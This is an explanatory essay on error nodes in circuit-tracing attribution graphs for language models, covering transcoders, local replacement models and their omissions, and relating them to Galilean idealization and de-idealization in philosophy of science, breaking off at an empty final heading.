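# Error nodes in attribution graphs and the idealization they record

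## How circuit tracing rewrites a model's computation

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining why a language model gave a particular output on a particular prompt. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The method replaces the parts of a model that people find hardest to read with a substitute built from simpler units called features. Each feature is active on few inputs and often corresponds to something a person can name. A graph then shows how the features act on one another between the prompt and the output. The substitute never reproduces the original exactly, so the graph also includes error nodes for whatever the substitute misses. These are unlabeled, but each has a size and an effect.

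### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that the network's layers update in turn. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added.

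A layer has two main parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. For each position, an attention head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, called the attention pattern, and takes a weighted sum of what it copies from them. The MLP works on one position at a time. In its simplest form, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are its neurons. Before each part, a normalization step divides the vector by a measure of its size. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and gives tokens with higher logits a higher probability of coming next.

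Neurons are mostly poor units for explaining a model's computation. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give the usual reasons. A single neuron fires in response to many concepts, probably because the model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers call this sharing of neurons between concepts superposition. Neurons are also nonzero so often that it is difficult to tell when one is really firing. Ameisen and colleagues still expect graphs of raw neurons to yield useful insights, but in their comparisons learned features were much more interpretable.

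### Transcoders and the price of sparsity

A transcoder is a network that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input through a few active features. If $x$ is the input of the MLP and $y$ its true output, the transcoder computes

$$a = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the reconstruction of $y$. The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ holds one direction per feature, and a feature's activation, its entry in $a$, depends on how far the input points in that direction. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds the vector that each feature adds to the output when it is active. There are many more features than dimensions in the stream, often 32 times as many or more. For $f$, Anthropic uses JumpReLU, which passes a number on unchanged if it lies above a threshold and otherwise gives zero.

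The older sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses the same equations to reconstruct its input activations, so it describes what the model represents at one point in the network. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input, which includes the effect of the nonlinearity, so it describes a computation the model performs.

In a per-layer transcoder (PLT) each feature writes only to the layer it replaces. Anthropic's method mainly uses a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read the stream at one layer and may write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones:

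$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the reconstruction at layer $\ell$ sums contributions from the features of every layer up to and including $\ell$. (*CLT-Forge*, by Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), defines the sum over strictly earlier layers.) Summing across layers shortens the explanation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT collapsed them all into features at layer 1. But each feature needs a decoder for every later layer, so there are many more parameters to train.

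Training minimizes the sum of two terms:

$$L = \sum_{\ell}\|\hat{y}^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The left-hand term is the squared error. The right-hand term penalizes activity, with $\lambda$ setting the penalty's overall scale and $c$ setting how quickly it rises. Since tanh rises from zero and levels off at one, a strongly active feature adds about $\lambda$ to the penalty however active it is, and the whole penalty is close to $\lambda$ times the number of active features.

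Activating one more feature on some input lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than about $\lambda$, so smaller discrepancies stay in the error. Raising $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a larger error, while lowering it gives a closer copy that is harder to read. Some error is therefore expected even when training succeeds. Larger dictionaries of features reduce the error, but much of it remained at the sizes that Ameisen and colleagues tried. Their largest CLT for an 18-layer research model, with 10 million features, had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5% and an average of 88 active features per token. Their 30-million-feature CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7% and an average of 235 active features per token.

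### From the replacement model to the local replacement model

The replacement model is the original model with its MLP layers swapped for transcoders and no correction for error. Attention runs as usual. Each transcoder was trained on the original model's activations but now receives input that already contains the errors of the layers below, so errors compound. Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's, using prompts on which the 18-layer model was right but less than 80% confident. With their largest CLT, the tokens matched 50% of the time. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, an independent replication on GPT-2 Small by the interpretability company Goodfire, the best CLT reached 59% token accuracy.

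That is respectable for a substitute so sparse, and not good enough for explaining a given output, since on many prompts the substitute produces a different one. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model:

1. They substitute the transcoder's features for the MLP neurons at every layer and token position.
2. They freeze the attention patterns and the normalization denominators, using the values from the original model's run on this prompt as constants.
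3. They add back the reconstruction error, $e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$, as another constant at every layer and position.

After the last step, each layer passes on $\hat{y}^{\ell} + (y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell})$, which equals $y^{\ell}$. Every layer therefore receives the same input as in the original model, and the logits match exactly. This match isn't evidence that the transcoder is good, because adding back the error guarantees it. An untrained transcoder with random weights would also match exactly, but with larger errors to add back.

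Freezing the attention weights and the normalization denominators makes the computation between features linear. An attention head's output at position $c$ is a weighted sum over positions, $\sum_{c'} \alpha_{cc'}\,W_{OV}\,x_{c'}$, where $W_{OV}$ is a fixed matrix of the head. The weights $\alpha_{cc'}$ normally depend on the stream in a complicated way, but when they are held constant, doubling what the head copies doubles its output. Normalization also becomes linear, because it now divides by a constant instead of a number that changes with the vector. The MLP's nonlinearity drops out because the features bridge it. Only addition and multiplication by constants remain between one feature's decoder and a later feature's encoder, so the only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold inside each feature.

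Each local replacement model applies to only one prompt, because the attention patterns and errors it uses change with the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. The frozen attention patterns show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the attention heads moved it.

### Building the attribution graph

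An attribution graph lays out the linear effects in the local replacement model. It has four kinds of node:

- embedding nodes, one for each token of the prompt
- feature nodes, one for each feature active at a given position
- error nodes, one for each layer and position, which carry the reconstruction error and have no incoming edges
- output nodes for the likeliest next tokens. The library circuit-tracer takes the top ten, or fewer if fewer already cover 95% of the probability.

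The edge from a source feature $s$, at layer $\ell_s$ and position $c_s$, to a target feature $t$, at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$, has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{c_s,\ell\,\to\,c_t,\ell_t}\; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

Circuit tracing computes an edge's weight by carrying the vector that the source writes at each layer through the frozen network to the place where the target reads, measuring how far it points in the target's encoder direction, adding up the results, and multiplying by the source's activation $a_s$. The matrix that carries the vector, the Jacobian $J$, sums over every route through attention heads and residual connections. It leaves out routes through other MLPs because those run through other features and have their own edges. With a per-layer transcoder, the sum over layers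 has a single term. For an embedding or error node, the node's vector replaces the source's activation and decoder.

To take made-up numbers, if a source has an activation of 5 and its weight to the target is 0.4, the edge is 2. Apart from any constant bias terms, the target's preactivation, its value before the threshold, is the sum of all its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

The graph therefore splits each feature's preactivation into parts that sum to it exactly, and some of those parts come from error nodes. One backward pass through the frozen network computes all the edges into one target, so the compute required grows with the number of active features. Users often cap that number. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, keeps only the 7,500 most influential feature nodes.

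Even for a short prompt the edges can run into the millions, so pruning comes next. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If $M$ is the resulting matrix, then

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I-M)^{-1} - I$$

adds up the strength of all paths, of any length, between each pair of nodes, and so gives each node's total influence on the output. The algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of that influence and, among their edges, those that account for about 98% of what remains. Typically this leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues say openly that they chose the thresholds by hand and that the choice is arbitrary. Other work sets them a little differently: in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) the edge threshold is 95%. What survives is still dense,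 and analysts usually group features with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand before they read anything off it.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

A common example is the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Anthropic's researchers first studied it in their own models, and Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. In Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer*, a public web interface for such graphs, the prompt has eleven tokens: nine words, a colon and a start-of-text marker. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, so the full graph can have up to 286 error nodes, one per token at each layer.

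The readable part of the graph begins at the embedding of "Dallas". Its edges lead to features at the same position that Hanna and colleagues labelled "Texas". Other features respond to "capital" and "state". Attention carries the output of all these features to the final token, "is", where further features promote the names of capital cities, and the logit for "Austin" goes up. The model appears to reach its answer partly by working out the state and then its capital. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint post by researchers from several organizations, also report shortcut paths in Gemma-2-2B that run from Dallas to Austin with no Texas step.

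Such a graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers usually test it by changing a feature and watching the output. Hanna and colleagues traced a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found features for California. On the Dallas prompt, they then multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value, in layers 16 to 21. In their plots, which word the prompt as "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", "Austin" was the top answer before the change, with a probability of 0.441. Afterwards "Sacramento" led with 0.303 and "Austin" had fallen to 0.087. This is good evidence that the features can determine which state's capital the model names, but weaker evidence about how much they contribute in an ordinary run, since both changes push activations far outside their normal range and the shortcut paths exist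 alongside the features.

### Who built it and what it runs on

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda traced circuits through per-layer transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), and mentioned that error nodes could be added. In Anthropic's paper, published on 27 March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues extended the method to cross-layer transcoders and included the error nodes.

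An open-source library, circuit-tracer, followed two months later. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as Anthropic Fellows, and Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia. The non-profit lab EleutherAI released a separate library, Attribute, and Goodfire wrote its own implementation for the GPT-2 replication. Draye and colleagues have since published tools for training CLTs and tried them on Llama-3.2-1B, which took 17 hours on one machine with eight H100 processors.

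The page for PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, at version 0.5.0 in May 2026, lists ready-made transcoders for these open models:

| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2B | 2B |
| Llama-3.2 | 1B | 1B |
| Qwen-3 | 0.6B to 14B | none listed |
| Gemma-3 | 270M to 27B | none listed |
| GPT-OSS | none listed | 20B |

Researchers have also begun to extend the method to attention and to models that process or generate images. In 2026, Neuronpedia added graphs from the OpenMOSS project that trace attention as well as MLPs. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts the method to diffusion models, which generate images, and keeps an error node for each MLP's reconstruction error. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes both images and text. The paper's definition of the graph lists token embeddings, active features and output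 logits as nodes, but not error nodes.

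## What an error node records and what it does not

An error node stands for a single vector, the reconstruction error $e^{\ell}_c = y^{\ell}_c - \hat{y}^{\ell}_c$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $c$. The graph combines all the reconstruction error at that location in this one unlabeled node, whatever its source. The dictionary may have no feature for a concept the model used. A feature may have fired too weakly, or fired when it should have stayed off, in which case the error contains the negative of its contribution. The error also includes discrepancies too small to justify another active feature.

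In a cross-layer transcoder, an error at one layer may come from a feature at an earlier layer. For example, a feature that reads the residual stream at layer 3 and has a poor decoder for layer 12 produces an error at layer 12.

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the local replacement model treats the error $e$ as a constant. In the original model, the error depends on earlier layers, because both the MLP's output and its reconstruction do. The graph omits that dependence, which is why Ameisen and colleagues describe error nodes as inputs that "pop out of nowhere".

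The fixed error term can be inaccurate even on the prompt it came from, once a researcher changes a feature. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), patching in exactly correct feature values but keeping the error term from before the intervention left a mean error of 0.269. Using the error term from the intervened run nearly eliminated the mismatch.

### Why the sums always balance

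A feature's preactivation equals the sum of its incoming edges. To see why this holds however good or bad the transcoder is, write $g_{\ell,c}$ for the direction in which a target $t$ effectively reads the MLP output at layer $\ell$ and position $c$, after the frozen attention heads and residual connections have carried it forward:

$$g_{\ell,c} = J_{c,\ell\,\to\,c_t,\ell_t}\,W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

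With attention and normalization frozen, the target's input is what the token embeddings contribute, $E_t$, plus what each earlier MLP output contributes. Leaving out constant bias terms,

$$h_t = E_t + \sum_{\ell,c} y^{\ell}_c\cdot g_{\ell,c} = E_t + \sum_{\ell,c}\hat{y}^{\ell}_c\cdot g_{\ell,c} + \sum_{\ell,c} e^{\ell}_c\cdot g_{\ell,c}$$

The step from the middle expression to the right-hand one uses only $y = \hat{y} + e$, which is true by definition for any $\hat{y}$. On the right, the first sum contains the features' edges and the second contains the error nodes' edges. A better transcoder moves some of the total from the second sum to the first.

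The same holds for an output logit. Its reading direction comes from the original model, so its total is identical for every possible transcoder, including one that outputs zero everywhere and leaves the graph with no features. A mismatch could reveal only a bug in the code.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose, for illustration, that the residual stream has two dimensions instead of thousands. An MLP's true output is $y = (3, 1)$, and a single active feature reconstructs it as $\hat{y} = (2.4, 0.4)$. The error is $e = y - \hat{y} = (0.6, 0.6)$. Its squared length is 0.72 and that of $y$ is 10, so by the usual measure of reconstruction the transcoder has missed 7.2% of the output.

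What a later feature receives depends on the direction in which it reads:

| Reading direction | From the feature | From the error | Total | Error's share of absolute input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 2.6 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 26% |
| (1, −1) | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0% |
| (−1, 4) | −0.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 69% |

The same 7.2% error supplies about a quarter of the first reader's input and none of the second's. For the third reader, the feature lowers the preactivation but the error raises it by more, so the feature's edge alone gives the wrong sign for the total.

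If a much worse feature that reconstructs $(1, -1)$ replaces the first, the error grows to $(2, 2)$, which has 80% of the squared length of $y$. The reader along $(1, 0.5)$ still gets 3.5 in total, but 3.0 of it now comes from the error. The reader along $(1, -1)$ gets 2.0 from the feature and nothing from the error, as before, although the error's squared length is eleven times what it was.

An error's effect on a target is the product of the error's length, the length of the target's reading direction, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Reconstruction scores measure only the error's length. In a stream of 2,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02, so a large error in a random direction could have little effect on most targets, while a small error aligned with an important target's reading direction could determine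 the output. Averages such as the 21.7% reconstruction error of the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore can't be converted into the errors' share of an explanation without computing the edges. Even when errors supply a large share of a feature's input, that share matters only to the extent that the feature affects the answer.

### How error nodes lost their incoming edges

The device is older than attribution graphs. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open model. They wrote each activation as

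$$x = \hat{x} + \epsilon(x)$$

and treated both the features in $\hat{x}$ and the error $\epsilon(x)$ as parts of the model's own computation. The errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations, which they called relatively significant.

Marks and colleagues ranked features and errors by the same measure, the indirect effect. For example, with the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", the metric can be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's indirect effect is the change in this metric when the model runs on the first prompt but the node takes the value it has on the second. Since a model has too many nodes to test one at a time, they estimated the effects from gradients and kept the nodes above a threshold. Their circuit for choosing a verb form across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", has 86 nodes. In the summary diagram,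 rectangles stand for features and triangles for errors.

The error nodes in these circuits can receive edges as well as send them, because $\epsilon(x)$ is a function of $x$, and earlier nodes help to determine $x$. Suppose a feature for plural subjects affects an error node, which in turn affects a feature that promotes plural verbs. These circuits can show the whole path, although the error node in the middle can't be interpreted. In an attribution graph, the same path would seem to start at the error node because the link from the plural-subject feature would be missing.

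*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* came between the two designs. Its attributions add up if the transcoder is assumed to make no error. Because real transcoders do make errors, it suggests adding error nodes like those of Marks and colleagues, to represent both the transcoder's error and the paths that the researcher left out of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues used error nodes only for the transcoder's error, which they treated as a constant.

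Ameisen and colleagues keep their edges exact by not tracing backwards into error nodes. Doing so would mean differentiating through the MLP itself, and they use the transcoder to bypass the MLP's nonlinearity. Marks and colleagues had to approximate. They found that the approximation needing the least compute underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they switched to one that needs more compute because it averages gradients over ten steps. Ameisen and colleagues' choice is defensible, but it means the graph can't show where the missing part of the computation came from.

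Marks and colleagues expected the missing part to shrink. They described the errors as components their autoencoders had "not yet captured", and noticed that error nodes accounted for less of the effect in circuits built from better autoencoders, so the share might serve as a test of an autoencoder's quality. But a later Alignment Forum post, *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, argues that newer dictionary designs have made no progress in understanding the error, which might even be irreducible, and that black-box nodes defeat the purpose of looking for interpretable circuits. How much this objection matters depends on what the errors contain and do, which researchers have tested by removing and altering them.

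Some recent papers leave error nodes out of their definition of the graph, and it isn't always clear how they treat the error. For example, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* introduces the residual $e(x) = \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)$, where TC is the transcoder, and states that the circuit graph includes it as a separate error node. The definition that follows omits this node from its list and gives each node's preactivation as exactly the sum of its incoming attributions. That equation holds for the original model if the graph includes the error nodes. Without them, it holds only for the uncorrected replacement model, where the transcoder's reconstruction replaces the MLP's output. In the worked example, the reader along $(1, 0.5)$ would then get 2.6, and the graph would not include the missing 0.9.

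*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) has a similar mismatch. It describes a classifier trained to recognize faulty reasoning steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from the structure of each step's attribution graph. On arithmetic problems, the classifier ranked a faulty step above a sound one about 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best rival method. The main text lists input tokens, active features and output logits as the nodes, but an appendix shows that the graphs also contain error nodes. The classifier's inputs include how many error nodes remain after pruning and how much influence they have on the output.

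In their appendix, Zhao and colleagues call error nodes residual stream nodes and describe their influence as that of the model's "direct pass-through states". This doesn't match circuit-tracer, the library they used, in which Hanna and colleagues define error nodes by the reconstruction error alone. The edges already include information that passes straight along the residual stream. The distinction matters when interpreting the classifier, because a high influence of error nodes could mean that the model reasoned badly or that the transcoder reconstructed that step poorly.

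### Attention leaves no error

The error vector is the difference between two MLP outputs. Error nodes therefore cannot record a distortion that leaves those outputs equal or that enters the explanation after they are compared.

Frozen attention is the most serious case. The local replacement model copies the original's attention patterns, so there is no difference for an error node to record. The graph also does not show how the patterns came about. Ameisen and colleagues give an example that a very small model can handle: "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The next word is "Sally". Transformers typically solve this with an induction head, an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. Here the head attends to "Sally" because the token before it, "Aunt", is also the current token.

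An attribution graph for this prompt shows edges from "Sally" features to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the "Sally" logit. In effect, it attributes the prediction to the earlier occurrence of "Sally" and omits the mechanism, which is the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues found this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and concede that one could call it a step backwards, since older methods had already explained induction.

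Their example is a two-layer model that has attention and no MLPs. It has no MLP output to reconstruct, so its graph would contain no error nodes. The graph would pass any test based on reconstruction error and still omit the only interesting step.

Their other example is a multiple-choice question that asks in what year World War II ended and offers 1776 as (A), 1945 as (B) and 1865 as (C). Claude 3.5 Haiku answers B. The graph traces the answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", along with a direct path from the token "B" and some features that promote saying "B". It doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. When the researchers investigated further, they found three features that seem to fire on the correct option of multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these play a crucial role. They guess that attention uses such features to pick out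 the right option. They stress that much of this is conjecture, and mention that the model might instead tag "B" and "1945" as belonging together and attend straight back to the letter.

A word can also look unimportant in the graph because it works through attention. The 18-layer research model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph shows "National" having minimal influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word contributes mainly by shaping the attention patterns. Their perturbation experiments can't confirm or rule this out, because the experiments also hold attention at its original values. The edges also omit a similar but smaller effect of normalization, where a feature that changes the size of the residual stream changes how strongly every later component reads it.

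Attention is hard to add because a head's attention score is the product of a query, computed from the residual stream at the attending position, and a key, computed from the stream at the attended position. The score therefore has to be attributed to pairs of features. With an average of 235 active features per token in the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, there could be about 55,000 feature pairs for one head and one pair of positions.

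### Suppressed features, coarse labels and pruned nodes

The graph also shows only active features. Suppose a feature has two inputs, +4 and −6 (again made-up numbers). Its preactivation is −2, below the threshold, so it outputs zero and the graph omits both the feature and its edges. If zero is the correct output, the reconstruction is correct and the error contains nothing about the feature either.

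Sometimes we need to explain why a feature was inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found features that lead the model to say it can't answer, and features for known people and familiar questions that suppress them. To understand why the model makes up an answer about someone, we have to know what kept the "can't answer" features off. They found the relevant features by comparing pairs of prompts, one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and looking at features active on at least one prompt in each pair. This works when the researcher already suspects a contrast. Otherwise, the researcher has to pick a few suppressed features out of tens of millions of inactive ones, and the best proposal so far is to look for features that a single ablation would switch on.

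Feature labels play no part in calculating the error vectors, so swapping all the labels in a graph at random would leave every error vector unchanged. But people read the labels, and Ameisen and colleagues count the gap between a feature's label and its actual behaviour as another major source of error. They say the label is usually much too coarse to account for when and how strongly the feature fires.

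The researchers could check feature labels thoroughly only for addition, where they could run all 10,000 problems with two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. One feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, though examples from ordinary text had led them to think it represented sums ending in 5. The label "say 'during'" is also too broad. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve, so the features with that label must represent something narrower. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew. Larger transcoders have smaller reconstruction errors, so shrinking the error nodes this way can also make the features harder to name at a useful level.

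Pruning happens after the errors have been computed. When the algorithm deletes a feature node, it doesn't add the feature's contribution to an error node, so the remaining edges no longer add up to the target's preactivation, and the surviving error nodes don't show how much was removed. Ameisen and colleagues account for this by counting pruned nodes as error in their scores. One of these scores, completeness, is the average share of a node's inputs that does not come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output. For a prompt about the "International Advanced Security Group", the lightest pruning they list left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87, the default left 55 nodes and 0.70, and the heaviest left 27 nodes and 0.58. The transcoder and its reconstruction errors were the same each time, so pruning caused the entire drop.

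The simplified diagrams in papers omit even more. Researchers select the part of the pruned graph they find interesting and leave out necessary but dull features, such as those that indicate that the prompt is a math problem. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the model's behaviour these smaller diagrams account for.

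## Galilean idealization and what it takes to control one

Researchers who trace circuits expect to learn about a model from a stand-in they know is wrong in places. Physicists have worked like this since Galileo, who imagined a pendulum with a weightless wire and no air resistance. He stated that the time of its swing is proportional to the square root of the wire's length. Wayne points out in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization* that Galileo knew his real pendulums didn't behave exactly like this.

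A Galilean idealization is a deliberate distortion that makes a problem tractable and that scientists intend to remove later. The philosopher Ernan McMullin named it in *Galilean Idealization* (1985). He argued that people can learn truths from models containing known falsehoods, and his argument depends on removing the distortion. If a scientist puts a neglected complication back and the predictions improve, the simple version had probably captured something of the real structure, because otherwise it would be hard to explain why the correction helped.

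Jebeile and Kennedy (2015), in *Explaining with Models*, call this the de-idealization thesis and list Laymon and Nowak among its other defenders. According to this thesis, a model explains only if correcting its distortions would make it a more accurate representation. A model can therefore meet this condition before anyone has corrected it.

McMullin also wanted the corrections to come from theory. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) quotes his view that a model that relies on corrections theory does not justify is "suspect, no matter how good the predictive results". The same suspicion applies to adding back the reconstruction error, because doing so would correct the output of any transcoder, however inaccurate.

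### Bohr's atom and Sommerfeld's correction

McMullin's example is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of hydrogen. The electron travels around the nucleus in one of a fixed set of orbits, and the atom emits light when the electron drops from one orbit to a lower one. The energy of orbit number $n$, in electronvolts, is

$$E_n = -\frac{13.6}{n^2}$$

In his model of the hydrogen atom, Bohr treated the nucleus as infinitely heavy and so at rest. He used Newton's mechanics for the electron and ignored relativity. He also assumed that an orbiting electron doesn't radiate, although classical physics implies that it should. Luo and Chua note that Bohr began with elliptical orbits and remarked that the choice of shape made no difference for a single electron, though philosophers often list circular orbits among his idealizations. The model correctly predicted the Rydberg constant, which sets the wavelengths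 of hydrogen's spectral lines, to three figures.

Arnold Sommerfeld put relativity back in 1916. In the lowest orbit the electron moves at about 1/137 of the speed of light. Relativistic corrections scale with the square of that ratio, so they should be around five parts in 100,000. Writing $\alpha$ for 1/137 and keeping only the largest correction, Sommerfeld's energies are

$$E_{n,k} = -\frac{13.6}{n^2}\left[1 + \frac{\alpha^2}{n^2}\left(\frac{n}{k} - \frac{3}{4}\right)\right]$$

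where $k$ runs from 1 to $n$ and labels the shape of the orbit. For $n = 2$ there are two shapes, and their energies differ by $\alpha^2/4$, or about 13 parts per million. Bohr's single level is really two levels very close together, which is why some of hydrogen's lines turn out to be tight clusters when examined closely. For an electron much slower than light, the bracket approaches one and Bohr's formula returns.

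So Bohr's neglect of relativity caused almost no error in the energies, but it gave the wrong number of levels. Whether an idealization is acceptable depends on what someone wants to conclude from it.

A successful correction doesn't show that the model has the right parts, either. In modern quantum mechanics the electron has no orbit, and the same fine splitting depends partly on the electron's spin, which Sommerfeld's theory lacked. Jebeile and Kennedy report Margaret Morrison's general objection that a corrected model sometimes contradicts the model it came from, and that no stable structure then runs through the corrections. This weakens McMullin's inference from improvement to real structure, but not the narrower claim that physicists could say how far to trust Bohr's energies.

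### Idealization and approximation

An approximation is an inexact description of the thing one is studying. An idealization, in a distinction that Bakshi (2022), in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*, takes from John Norton, is a different system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties describe the thing inexactly. Norton's example is a body of unit mass falling from rest through air, with a drag $\mu$ times its speed:

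$$\frac{dv}{dt} = g - \mu v, \qquad v(t) = \frac{g}{\mu}\left(1 - e^{-\mu t}\right) = gt - \frac{g\mu t^2}{2} + \cdots$$

Dropping every term that contains $\mu$ leaves $v = gt$. This equation describes the body falling in air only approximately. It is exactly true of a different body falling in a vacuum, and someone who reasons about that second body is using an idealization.

The discarded terms show how large the formula's error is and how long the formula stays usable. To first order, it overstates the speed by a fraction $\mu t/2$. If $\mu$ is 0.01 per second, the error is 1% after two seconds. After 100 seconds it is 58%, calculated from the full solution.

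In circuit tracing, a transcoder's output is an approximation, while the replacement model is an idealization.

In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Michael Weisberg distinguishes Galilean idealization, which omits detail with the intention of restoring it later, from two other kinds. Minimalist idealization keeps only the core causes of a phenomenon, with no plan to add the rest. The third kind is the use of multiple models.

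### Can anyone put the details back?

Weisberg says Galilean idealization ultimately aims for a complete representation of the target. Hardly any model has ever met that standard. Luo and Chua observe that, by that standard, Bohr's atom would have had no justification in the 1920s, because nobody yet knew what was inside a proton.

Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, question whether removal is even the right picture. Scientists rarely start with the full situation and strip it down, so there is no sequence of steps to run backwards. They often start with a simple model and build outwards. Drawing mostly on economics, Knuuttila and Morgan describe several ways in which this goes wrong:

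- A restored factor may depend on factors already in the model and change how they behave.
- Many neglected factors, each too small to matter, may matter together.
- Some assumptions hold the mathematics together, so the model falls apart without them.

They also give a case where it is unclear what the correction would be. The economist Frank Knight imagined a person with perfect knowledge and foresight. He later described this person as a slot machine with no intelligence, so a realistic version would need the ability to reason as well as some ignorance.

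Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, raises a related objection. Many defences of idealization assume that a model divides into accurate parts, which account for its success, and inaccurate parts, which distort only what is irrelevant. Rice denies that models generally divide this way. These objections are serious for anyone who expects to correct one assumption at a time, but they don't show that correction always fails. Peruzzi and Cevolani (2021), in *Defending De-idealization in Economic Modeling*, answer the critics with a case study of models from industrial organization theory.

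Robert Batterman has a different complaint, which Knuuttila and Morgan also discuss. He finds it odd to justify an idealization by the prospect of removing it. He argues that adding detail to a minimal model can defeat its purpose, and that some explanations in physics need idealizations that no one can gradually remove. A standard example is treating boiling and other phase transitions as if matter had infinitely many molecules. Luo and Chua think later work has largely dealt with this worry, because a large finite number of molecules can account for what people observe.

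Wayne finds the difficulty in Galileo's own pendulum. If air resistance grew in proportion to speed, physicists could solve the corrected equation exactly, but for a real bob, part of the resistance grows with the square of the speed. The usual method of adding small corrections then breaks down over long times because some of the correction terms grow without limit. Another method works, but it starts by assuming that the pendulum keeps oscillating with a slowly changing amplitude, and Wayne argues that this assumption comes from watching pendulums, not from the equation. He concludes that the pendulum isn't a Galilean idealization. That follows if every step of the correction must be justified by theory. But by Wayne's own account the method gives the motion to any desired accuracy, which is enough for a physicist who only needs to know how far off Galileo's law is.

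Angela Potochnik goes furthest, arguing that idealizations are both rampant and unchecked. She says that scientists make little effort to remove them or control their influence, and that some are permanent because they help represent the causes that matter. Luo and Chua reply that she has a very demanding check in mind, a demonstration that everything left out is unimportant. They agree that scientists seldom provide one, but argue that scientists routinely check their models in more modest ways.

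### Closeness to something more realistic

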